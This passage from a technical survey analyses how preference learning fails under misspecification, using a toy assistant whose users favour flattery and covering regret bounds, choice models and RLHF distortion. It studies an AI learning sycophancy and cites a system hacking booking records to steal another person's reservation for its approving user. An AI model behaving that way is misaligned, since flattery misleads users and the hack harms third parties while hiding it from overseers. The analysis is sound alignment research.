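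Kallus (2025) discusses the same gap in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, which develops three methods for training language models on people's comparisons without assuming a particular choice model. His theorems assume that the class contains the best policy. If it doesn't, he expects each method to tend toward the policy that best fits the comparisons by that method's own criterion. The three methods may then arrive at different policies, and none of these is necessarily the member of the class closest to the truth.

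Kallus says that ruling this out requires an extra condition, roughly that the fit must get worse in proportion to the distance from the truth. Without it, a method may prefer a model that fits people's preferences well but leads to a poorer policy. He leaves the full theory of this case to future work. The assistant's class fails any condition of this kind, because moving from $h_3$ to $h_1$ improves the fit but makes the advice worse.

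### Feedback that does not reveal true value

A bound on estimation error needs feedback that depends on the true values, and users' choices may not provide it. In a hypothetical second world, users really do want flattery, which is worth 3 to them, while correction is worth −2 and silence 0. Their choices follow the same percentages as in the original world, but they are picking what is good for them rather than giving in to praise they would rather not have.

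The list of candidates is the same in both worlds. Its best advice is silence in the original world, worth 0, and flattery in the second, worth 3. This gives the following in-class regrets:

| Reply | Original world | Second world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Every reply has an in-class regret of at least 1 when averaged over the two worlds. So the learner's in-class regret is at least 1 in one of them, even if it chooses at random. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the records look the same in both worlds.

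*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a more general version of this argument. Its two worlds have different rewards only in the fraction of situations where the feedback is biased. If the feedback differs too little between the worlds for the learner to tell them apart with a limited number of questions, the learner must lose value in at least one of them. The difficulty depends on how common the biased situations are, how strong the bias is, and how much the rewards differ.

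The planner in the treatment problem is in a much better position, because the trial records what happened to people under each treatment. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan quote a bound on the planner's expected regret, due to Kitagawa and Tetenov:

$$C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the trial, $M$ is the range of possible outcomes, $\kappa$ is a lower limit on anyone's chance of receiving either treatment, and $C$ is a constant. $V$ is the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of cases the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Rules that set a threshold on a single grade have a VC dimension of 2. Quadrupling the number of people halves the bound. The bound limits the true shortfall from the best permitted rule because the data are the outcomes the planner cares about.

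Theorems about learning from comparisons need an assumption in place of observed outcomes. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a common way of collecting comparisons, in which a judge picks the best of $N$ answers and that answer is paired with a rejected one in the training data. The paper assumes that the judge always picks the answer with the highest true reward. Its accuracy bound also assumes that the class contains the reward function that unlimited data would lead to, so the bound covers only estimation error.

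Within those assumptions, Pukdee and colleagues show that estimation error depends on which answers people compare as well as how many comparisons they make. A larger $N$ makes each comparison more informative but leaves out many comparisons between middling answers. In their synthetic experiment, a larger $N$ worked better with little data, but with 131,072 comparisons, $N = 2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$. None of this would help the assistant, whose users often pick the reply with the lowest true value.

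Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accept that the true human reward is generally outside the class of reward models. They improve the fit by giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. They prove that, with enough data, the reweighted model fits as well as the best reward model in the class, but add that training with this correction may not reach an optimal policy.

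### When a candidate is close to the truth

If a candidate's values are nearly right, low regret by its own values should mean low true regret. A short lemma makes this precise. Write $u_h(x)$ for the value that candidate $h$ assigns to option $x$, and $u^*(x)$ for the true value. Suppose that there are numbers $a > 0$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that, for every option $x$,

$$|a\,u_h(x) + c - u^*(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

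Then the true regret of any policy is at most $a$ times its model-scored regret, plus $2\varepsilon$:

$$R_{\text{true}} \le a R_h + 2\varepsilon.$$

To prove it, note that a policy's value is an average over options. So $aV_h + c$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ for every policy as well. For the best policy $\pi^*$ this gives

$$V^*(\pi^*) \le aV_h(\pi^*) + c + \varepsilon \le aV_h(\pi_h) + c + \varepsilon,$$

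where the last step holds because no policy has a higher $V_h$ than $\pi_h$. For the learner's policy,

$$V^*(\pi) \ge aV_h(\pi) + c - \varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels $c$ and leaves $a\big(V_h(\pi_h) - V_h(\pi)\big) + 2\varepsilon$, as required.

The factor of 2 is necessary, because a candidate can underrate the best option and overrate another. Suppose two options have true values of $2\varepsilon$ and 0, and the candidate rates both at $\varepsilon$. A learner that picks the worse option has no model-scored regret and a true regret of $2\varepsilon$. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) bounds the shortfall for a task with $H$ steps by $(2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_{\text{net}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{stat}})H$, where the $2\varepsilon H$ again comes from the misfit of the class.

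The lemma allows any positive $a$ and any $c$ because rescaling a candidate's values or adding a constant to them doesn't change its recommendation. Kallus similarly measures error after choosing the most favourable scale and shift, and proves that if this error is small, the error in the policy is small too. His measure averages the error over typical answers, while the lemma uses the largest error on any option.

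For $h_1$, the lemma turns out to be useless. With a given $a$, the best choice of $c$ makes $2\varepsilon$ equal to the largest value of $u^* - a u_{h_1}$ minus the smallest. The three values are

- $-2 - 3a$ for flattery,
- $3 - a$ for correction,
- $0$ for silence.

As long as $a$ is at most 3, correction has the largest value and flattery the smallest, so $2\varepsilon = 5 + 2a$. Larger values of $a$ give a larger result. The bound therefore tightens toward 5 as $a$ approaches 0. In that limit, $h_1$ no longer affects the formula, and the bound shows only that the true regret is at most 5, which already follows from the true values ranging from −2 to 3.

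The same happens with $h_2$ and $h_3$. For any candidate that ranks the worst option above the best one, $2\varepsilon$ is larger than the full range of true values, whatever the positive scale.

A fourth candidate, $h_4$, assigns 2 to correction, 1 to silence and 0 to flattery. With $a = 2.5$ and $c = -2.25$, these values become 2.75, 0.25 and −2.25. The true values are 3, 0 and −2, so $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and a learner that follows $h_4$ has a true regret of at most 0.5. Its regret is in fact zero, because correction has the highest value under both $h_4$ and the true values.

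The case of $a$ near zero also shows why the raw distance between two lists of values is a bad measure of misfit. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two reward functions can be as close as you like and still rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, if any reward function that isn't constant is multiplied by a tiny number, the result is close to its own negative, which reverses the ranking.

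Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances between reward functions that first remove differences with no effect on the ranking of policies, then put both functions on a common scale. They prove that worst-case regret is low when the distance is small and high when it is large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a distance "sound" if it gives the upper bound on regret and "complete" if it gives the lower bound.

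For a single choice like the assistant's, one version of the recipe is to subtract the average from each list of values, divide the list by its Euclidean length, and measure the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when the two lists have the same ranking with proportional gaps, and 2 when they are exact opposites. The distance from the true values is 1.77 for $h_1$, 1.997 for $h_2$, 1.79 for $h_3$ and 0.11 for $h_4$. So $h_2$, the second-best predictor, is almost the exact opposite of what users want. The assistant's designer couldn't calculate these distances, though, because they depend on the true values, as $\varepsilon$ does.

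### Large errors that do no harm

A small $\varepsilon$ guarantees low regret, but regret can also be low when $\varepsilon$ is large. A candidate that rated correction at 2, flattery at 1 and silence at −9 would be badly wrong about silence but would still rank the right reply first. Its true regret is zero, even though its smallest $2\varepsilon$ is about 4.7.

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) studies when learning algorithms benefit from this kind of luck. In its simplest example, a learner chooses between two actions and observes the reward of the one it takes. Its model assumes that the first action is worth $3\theta$ and the second $\theta$, for some unknown number $\theta$. The actions are really worth 20 and 18. Whatever the value of $\theta$, at least one estimate is off by at least 8.5, although the actions differ by only 2. But every average of the observed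 rewards leads to a positive $\theta$, so the learner always correctly rates the first action higher.

(The lemma would find no misfit in this example, because with two options a suitable scale and constant can fit any pair of values in the right order. With three or more options they usually can't.)

Banerjee and Gopalan describe the full set of true rewards for which a linear model puts the best action first, whatever mix of actions the learner has tried. For these rewards, standard algorithms have total regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, even if the misfit is very large. Outside the set, a misfit of $\rho$ can cause regret proportional to $\rho T$ in the worst case. A designer who doesn't know the true rewards can't check whether they belong to this set.

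A less demanding condition than uniform closeness allows larger errors on worse options. In the version given by *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), the error on an option may be as large as $\rho$ times the option's true regret, plus $\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is less than 1. It takes only a line or two to see what this buys. Suppose the model's favourite option has a true regret of $g$. The model can overrate it by at most $\rho g + \varepsilon$, so its rating is at least $(1-\rho)g - \varepsilon$ below the true value of the best option. The best option's own rating is at most $\varepsilon$ below that value. The favourite must have the higher rating of the two, so

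$$g \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0$, this is the $2\varepsilon$ from the lemma. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the regret is zero as long as the error on each bad option is smaller than that option's own regret. For example, the assistant could overrate flattery by 4.9 and still choose correctly. On $h_1$'s own scale, flattery is overrated by exactly 5 and correction is underrated by 2, so the assistant chooses wrongly.

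### Adding candidates to the list

The designer can reduce approximation error by adding candidates. If the designer adds $h_4$, the first candidate on the assistant's list to recommend correction, the approximation error falls from 3 to 0. The limit on prediction regret rises only from 1.10 to 1.39.

The assistant will still flatter, because $h_4$ predicts users' choices badly, with an average log loss of 1.018. After 100 comparisons the expected log odds of $h_1$ over $h_4$ are about 42. The true regret remains 5, but now all of it is estimation error.

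Suppose the designer now includes every possible assignment of values to the three replies. The Bradley-Terry model that best fits the users' choices then rates flattery at about 2.0, correction at 1.5 and silence at 0. Its average log loss is 0.501, almost equal to the floor of 0.499. The learner still chooses flattery, the worst reply, even though the class contains the exact true values. Enlarging the class removed the approximation error, but the learner didn't select the better candidates because they fit the users' choices less well.

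If the learner observes noisy rewards for its actions, a larger class can do more good, and the designer faces the usual trade-off. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) has a bound that shows both sides of it. Let $\zeta$ be the largest error of a good reward model in a class of $N$ models. Over $T$ rounds, the total squared difference between that model and the one the learner fits is, with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$, at most a constant times

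$$\ln\frac{2TN}{\delta} + T\zeta^2.$$

With a million models, 10,000 rounds, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, the logarithm is about 27 and the misfit term is 100. A larger class that cut $\zeta$ to 0.05 would lower the misfit term by 75, so it could contain up to $e^{75}$ times as many models without worsening the bound. The misfit term grows in proportion to $T$, while the logarithm barely grows. With the original class, the misfit term exceeds the logarithm after about 2,500 rounds.

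A designer with little data may still prefer a small class. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) describes an algorithm that starts with a small class and moves to a larger one only when a statistical test shows that the small one is inadequate. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan instead compare classes by estimated welfare, with a penalty for complexity. They prove that their rule balances approximation error against estimation error about as well as a planner who knew the right class in advance. Both methods rely on observed losses or outcomes. If the assistant used its choice data the same way, it would test whether a larger class predicts users' choices better.

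At the far end of the trade-off, the class is so rich that the bound is uninformative. For example, a class could contain one candidate for each of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible sequences of answers to 20 comparisons, with each candidate predicting its own sequence with certainty. Whatever answers users give, one candidate will have predicted them all, with a log loss of zero. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most $\ln 2^{20} \approx 13.9$, which is the same as the loss from giving every answer a probability of one half.

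After any number of answers, half of the surviving candidates predict one answer to the next comparison and half predict the other, so the mixture gives the two answers equal probability. The learner therefore cannot predict the next answer better than chance, even though its list contains a perfect candidate and its regret bound is valid.

This problem can arise even when outcomes are observed. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan note that when the class has infinite VC dimension and outcomes can depend on people's characteristics in any way, no rule's worst-case regret is guaranteed to shrink at any particular rate. They connect this to Jörg Stoye's result that, in such a setting, assigning treatments by coin toss has the lowest possible worst-case regret at any sample size. A useful guarantee therefore requires restricting the class or how outcomes depend on characteristics.

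### Optimisation error

So far, the learner has been able to find the policy that its chosen candidate rates highest. This is easy with three replies but hard with all the replies a language model could write, so the search adds a third source of error.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, add this term to the standard split for prediction. They let the training algorithm stop once its average loss on the training data is within a tolerance $\rho$ of the lowest possible. The total excess loss is then the sum of approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error, where the optimisation error is the extra expected loss from stopping early. They summarise the typical effects of three changes as follows:

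| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class | Falls | Rises | Depends | Rises |
| More data | No effect | Falls | Depends | Rises |
| Looser tolerance | No effect | No effect | Rises | Falls |

The designer can make the optimisation error negligible when data are scarce and computing time is plentiful. When computing time is the limit, optimising roughly and using the time saved to process more examples can work better. Bottou and Bousquet find that stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model after looking at one random example, is among the worst methods for minimising the training loss but among the best for reducing the expected loss in a fixed time.

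Their analysis of computing time holds the class fixed, so it leaves out approximation error. They say they could not deal with that error meaningfully without discussing "the thorny issue of feature selection", the choice of what information the model uses.

For policies, the corresponding split takes the policy $\hat\pi$ that the learner would follow if it optimised its learned values perfectly:

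$$R_{\text{true}} = \underbrace{V^*(\pi^*) - \max_h V^*(\pi_h)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\max_h V^*(\pi_h) - V^*(\hat\pi)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{V^*(\hat\pi) - V^*(\pi)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

*Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* includes a similar term for optimisation error in its regret bound. Some numerical algorithms provide an upper limit on how far their solution is from the optimum. Without that limit, the optimisation error stays in the bound as an unknown quantity.

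That limit concerns estimated value, and poor optimisation can increase true value. Suppose the assistant optimises $h_1$ poorly, flattering 60% of the time and staying silent otherwise. Its regret by $h_1$'s values rises from 0 to 1.2. Its average true value also rises, from −2 to −1.2, because silence is better for the user than flattery. The optimisation error is −0.8, and the true regret falls from 5 to 4.2.

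## Wrong values, wrong choice models and people who disagree

A learner with unlimited data and perfect optimisation can still fall far short of what people want, because its assumptions may be false. Its list of candidate value models may leave out something people value, or its choice model may misdescribe how they choose. The data may also come from many people who want different things, while every candidate describes a single person.

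If the right values are among the candidates but a wrong choice model leads the learner to choose others, the loss is the permanent kind of estimation error, which more data won't reduce.

### Values missing from the list

When the candidates leave out something people value, the approximation error can be as large as the scale of values allows. Suppose values range from 0 to 1 and no candidate recommends a particular option. If people value that option at 1 and everything else at 0, the candidates' best recommendation is worth 0 and the approximation error is 1. The list of candidates doesn't rule out those values, so unless every option has a candidate that recommends it, any limit on the approximation error needs an assumption about what people value.

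A very long list can still have this problem if all its candidates leave out the same thing the person values. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan describes a robot that has to clean a room containing a carefully built house of cards. Suppose that sweeping everything away scores 10 for tidiness, working around the cards scores 9, and the owner values the house of cards at 5. A million candidates that differ only in how much weight they give tidiness will all rank sweeping first. Sweeping is worth 10 to the owner and working around the cards is worth 14, so the approximation error is 4. If the owner valued the house of cards at 500, the candidates would still rank sweeping first, and the error would be 499.

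Dragan says she used to worry that a robot would lack the knowledge that people care about such things. Language models now have that knowledge, but she now worries that it doesn't reach the objective developers train the system to pursue, because they learn that objective from human feedback instead. She considers asking the model what people want a promising alternative, but found that a model's answer to a moral question could reverse when she dropped the request for an explanation.

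### The right values with the wrong choice model

We now add a candidate $h^*$ to the assistant's list. It has the true values (−2 for flattery, 3 for correction and 0 for silence) and, like the other candidates, predicts choices with the Bradley-Terry rule.

| | Users' actual choices | Forecast of $h^*$ | Forecast of $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery over correction | 60% | 0.7% | 88% |
| Flattery over silence | 90% | 12% | 95% |
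| Correction over silence | 80% | 95% | 73% |
| Average log loss | 0.499 | 1.861 | 0.596 |

Predictions based on the true values are much worse than a coin toss, which would have a loss of 0.693. After only ten comparisons, the expected odds are roughly 300,000 to one in favour of $h_1$ over the true values, because the choice model does not account for people who pick flattery but would rather not have it.

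Letting the learner estimate how noisy people's choices are doesn't help. Before applying the rule, it could multiply the true values by any number $b \ge 0$, where a smaller $b$ means noisier choices. The best fit is $b = 0$, which treats every choice as a coin toss. For each pair, we can multiply the difference in true value by the gap between the actual choice frequency and one half. The products are −0.5, −0.8 and 0.9. Their sum is negative, so the fit gets worse as soon as $b$ rises above zero. The learner would therefore model users as choosing at random rather than as valuing correction most.

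### Different values that predict the same choices

The true values could fit the users' choices under a different choice model. Suppose users follow the logistic rule, except that they halve each reply's value and add 3 if the reply praises them. The three replies then have effective scores of 2, 1.5 and 0. These are the scores in the previous section's best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, where they represented the users' values.

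As with the two worlds in the previous section, the learner has two explanations of the same record. Either these scores are the users' values, or users have the true values and a weakness for praise. Any given record is equally probable under either explanation, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. Yet the learner should flatter users if the first explanation is right and correct them if the second is.

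Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume that the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that one such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy.

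Without an assumption about the planner, then, behaviour doesn't limit what the person might want. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to bound the resulting regret from below. Whatever the learner does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. This follows from pairing each reward function $R$ with its negative. If a policy has regret $r$ under $R$, its regret under $-R$ is the range between the best and worst policies minus $r$, so at least one of the two regrets is half the range or more. In the assistant example the range is 5, so every reply has a regret of at least 2.5 under the true values or under their negatives.

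The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the policy also provides a way to compute the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But three useless pairs are almost as simple as that:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
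- a perfectly greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always picks the action with the lowest reward, with the negative of that reward.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in any explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's real reward function from its opposite.

These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would endorse is much longer than the useless ones. That explanation would have to specify many particular facts about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

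Yet people routinely infer each other's preferences, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from observing behaviour alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough. In the assistant example, assuming that people tend to overrate praise would break the tie.

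### Misreading actions, information and plans

Someone who studies human behaviour would not propose a planner that ignores rewards. Steinhardt and Evans look at less extreme mistakes in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a person's reward function from their actions. The learner can be wrong about what the person can do, knows or is planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Dragan gives a similar example about feedback. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the system hacks the booking records to replace someone else's reservation. The user approves because they see only that they have a table.

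Steinhardt and Evans also simulate a procrastinator called Alice. She has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Doing the task has a utility of −1 for her, and the learner has to infer how much she values having it done. An optimal agent would do the task on the first day or not at all, so a learner that assumes optimal choice plus random noise treats each day of delay as evidence that she doesn't care about finishing it. After six days, it is very confident that she values the result at less than 1. When she finally does the task, it attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to its initial estimate.

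A second learner allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present. Given the same actions, it never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Here a better choice model helps because the designers knew which bias to include.

The same essay describes someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, while a model with the right goal that misjudges two days predicts only 98. The learner therefore selects the first model, even though it misses the goal of the work. A regret guarantee against the best predictor does not prevent this.

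Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the right goal should improve predictions of how the person works as well as whether they work. They call this reasonable but point to language modelling, where systems built on the tree structure of grammar predicted the next word less accurately than simpler systems that ignored it. They suggest finding the predictions most closely tied to the person's values and concentrating on getting those right.

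### How much error a choice model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers the case where a learner assumes one choice model while the person follows another. The assumed model is robust to this mistake if the learner still ends up with a reward function equivalent to the true one, which can mean either that the two have the same best policies or that they rank all policies in the same order. The paper gives exact conditions for this robustness for some common choice models.

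A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, gets the best policies right whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. This includes a person who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the person's noise level. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal choice can't tolerate any mistake in that assumption.

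The assistant's users don't meet even the generous condition. If we treat each pair as a situation with two actions, they take the worse action 60% of the time in one pair and 90% in another.

More surprisingly, the same paper shows that for a very broad class of choice models, being even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future breaks both kinds of equivalence, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of errors about how actions lead to outcomes. These results show only that some reward function will expose the mistake, and they don't distinguish a slightly wrong ranking from a disastrous one.

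Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error as the distance between the reward parameters $\theta$ that the learner infers and the true ones. The learner picks the parameters that make the observed actions most likely under its assumed choice model.

They prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set, any assumed choice model and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a true way of choosing that is within $\varepsilon$ of the assumed one in KL divergence, in every situation and for every reward. Yet if the person chooses that way, the learner's squared error in the parameters is more than half of the largest possible. The theorem also requires the observed actions to be the person's most likely ones, so the error isn't due to unlucky sampling.

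The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data set. A driver would have to be especially likely to press the pedal to one precise depth, and not to nearby depths. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and prove a more hopeful theorem for choice models that respond smoothly to the reward. The technical condition is strong log-concavity in the parameters, with a constant $c > 0$ that measures how sharply the data favour the right parameters. The expected squared error then satisfies

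$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D\big(\text{true choices} \,\|\, \text{assumed choices}\big),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's estimate, $\theta^*$ is the truth, and the average on the right is over the situations $s$ that the person actually encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so work on better choice models pays off.

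Hong and colleagues tested this in two simulated tasks. In the first, a simulated person moves around three small grid worlds, with a 30% chance of slipping in a direction they didn't choose. They can settle for a nearby square worth 1 or head for a goal worth more, and the learner has to infer how much more. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. The second task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the learner has to infer where the pad is. The researchers recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a model to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed choice model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

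In all of these experiments, a more accurate choice model led to a more accurate estimate of the reward. But the learner had to estimate only one number in each, and the kind of thing the person wanted was specified in advance. None of them tested whether the learner could detect that the player cared about something other than landing.

The bound can also be loose. Hong and colleagues show that the divergence due to a wrong discount factor is at most

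$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, this is 900, which is far too large to be informative.

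For the assistant, the logistic rule with the true values has a divergence of 1.36 per comparison from users' actual choices. This is about 14 times the divergence of $h_1$, so the positive theorem offers little reassurance. The theorem's conditions are also hard to check from data, and Hong and colleagues warn that relying on it when those conditions fail could result in "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

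### When users want different things

So far we have assumed that all users have the same values. Developers usually collect comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to all of them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine how much worse the result can be when people's values differ, even if each person's choices reflect their own values through the Bradley-Terry rule.

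Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. A higher $\beta$ means choices follow utilities more reliably. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method reaches, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users may get a third of the average utility they could have had.

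Some distortion is unavoidable when each user provides one comparison. Suppose that $\beta = 5$, that 20% of users value reply $a$ at 1 and every other reply at 0, and that the other 80% value $a$ at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The minority picks $a$ over any alternative 99% of the time, and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so $a$ wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. If the minority is slightly below 20%, $a$ wins exactly half, as does every other reply. No method can then identify $a$, although its average utility is about 0.20 and that of the others is about 0.08. If there are many replies, a method that guesses will nearly always miss $a$ and get about 0.08.

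The shape of the logistic curve causes the problem. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from one half. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user and many replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. The proof is short. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility of a policy, $\pi^*$ for the permitted policy with the highest $U$, and $\pi_N$ for the Nash policy. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, the logistic curve stays below a simple linear expression, so that the rate at which $\pi_N$ beats $\pi^*$ is at most

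$$\frac12 + \beta\big(L\,U(\pi_N) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)\big), \qquad L = \frac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \frac12}{\beta}.$$

But $\pi_N$ wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including $\pi^*$, so the expression in brackets can't be negative. Therefore $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi_N)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which is the formula above.

RLHF fits one reward model to everyone. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, behaves the same way in this analysis. If nothing limits how far the trained policy can move from the original model, both methods have a distortion of at most the square of the unavoidable factor and, for large $\beta$, at least about $\beta$.

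| $\beta$ | Unavoidable factor, matched by Nash learning | Upper limit for unconstrained RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers keep the policy close to the original model, usually by penalizing the KL divergence between them. The worst case for RLHF then grows exponentially with $\beta$. One version of the construction has $\beta = 10$ and three replies. One user in 2,000 values $b$ at 1 and the other replies at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. The comparison data contain $c$ about 10,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, so nearly all the evidence about $a$ and $b$ comes from how often they beat $c$. Both almost always lose, but the few users who prefer $b$ make it lose slightly less often than $a$, so $b$ gets a higher reward.

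That would be harmless if the policy could produce $c$. But if the original model almost never writes $c$ and the penalty keeps it that way, RLHF chooses $b$, with an average utility of 0.0005, over $a$, with an average utility of 0.1. The distortion is about 200, whereas Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 5. If the two replies in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF is unbounded, even for a fixed $\beta$.

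The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the model can write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the original model writes the compared replies, as is common. Nash learning's guarantee is relative to the permitted policies, so its benchmark is poor if the original model writes nothing good.

More importantly for the assistant, the whole analysis assumes that people choose what is good for them. In the assistant's data, people usually choose flattery over either correction or silence, so Nash learning would also produce an assistant that flatters.

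### Guarantees for each group

Average distortion can be low even when one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses the fact that many assistants know something about their users, for example from saved settings, and can reply differently to different people. Its method, GLHF, takes a list of groups in advance and learns one policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to.

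If the groups didn't overlap, a designer could run Nash learning on each. When groups overlap, a user may belong to several but can receive only one reply. Learning separately for each combination of memberships could mean solving up to $2^K$ problems for $K$ groups. GLHF avoids this split and still matches the unavoidable factor in every group at once as the data grow. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

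Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the factor can't be improved when group membership reveals nothing about preferences, but they have a better bound for when it does reveal something. Let $\rho$ be the difference between what a group's members would get from their individual favourites and what they get from the best single policy for the group. With enough data, GLHF falls short of that best single policy by at most $(L/\ell - 1)\rho$. With $\beta = 5$ and $\rho = 0.05$, this bound is 0.08. If all members share a favourite reply and the policy may choose it, the loss is zero.

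In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues simulated the comparisons used for training, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's real choices follow their ratings. The guarantee applies to groups the designer listed, so a minority that isn't listed has no guarantee of its own.

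### A fitted reward that reverses the tilt of the data

If people disagree with each other or with themselves, a single Bradley-Terry reward may fit no comparison well. It can even conflict with the data about which replies people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example with four replies to a user who holds a false belief. Replies $a$ and $b$ agree with the belief, and $c$ and $d$ correct it. The original model writes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows how often people prefer the reply in the row to the reply in the column.

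| | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 49.1% | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| $b$ | | 35.6% | 98.0% |
| $c$ | | | 5.6% |

Shapira and colleagues measure bias by the average log odds with which an agreeing reply beats a correcting one, weighted by how often the model writes each. There are four such pairs:

| Pair | Weight | Log odds | Weight × log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ against $c$ | 0.125 | −0.35 | −0.04 |
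| $a$ against $d$ | 0.042 | −1.94 | −0.08 |
| $b$ against $c$ | 0.625 | −0.59 | −0.37 |
| $b$ against $d$ | 0.208 | 3.89 | 0.81 |

The total is 0.316, which favours agreement. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards favour correction. They are −0.274 for $a$, 0.024 for $b$, 0.145 for $c$ and −0.281 for $d$, so agreeing replies get 0.066 less on average than correcting ones (0.064 if calculated from the rounded rewards).

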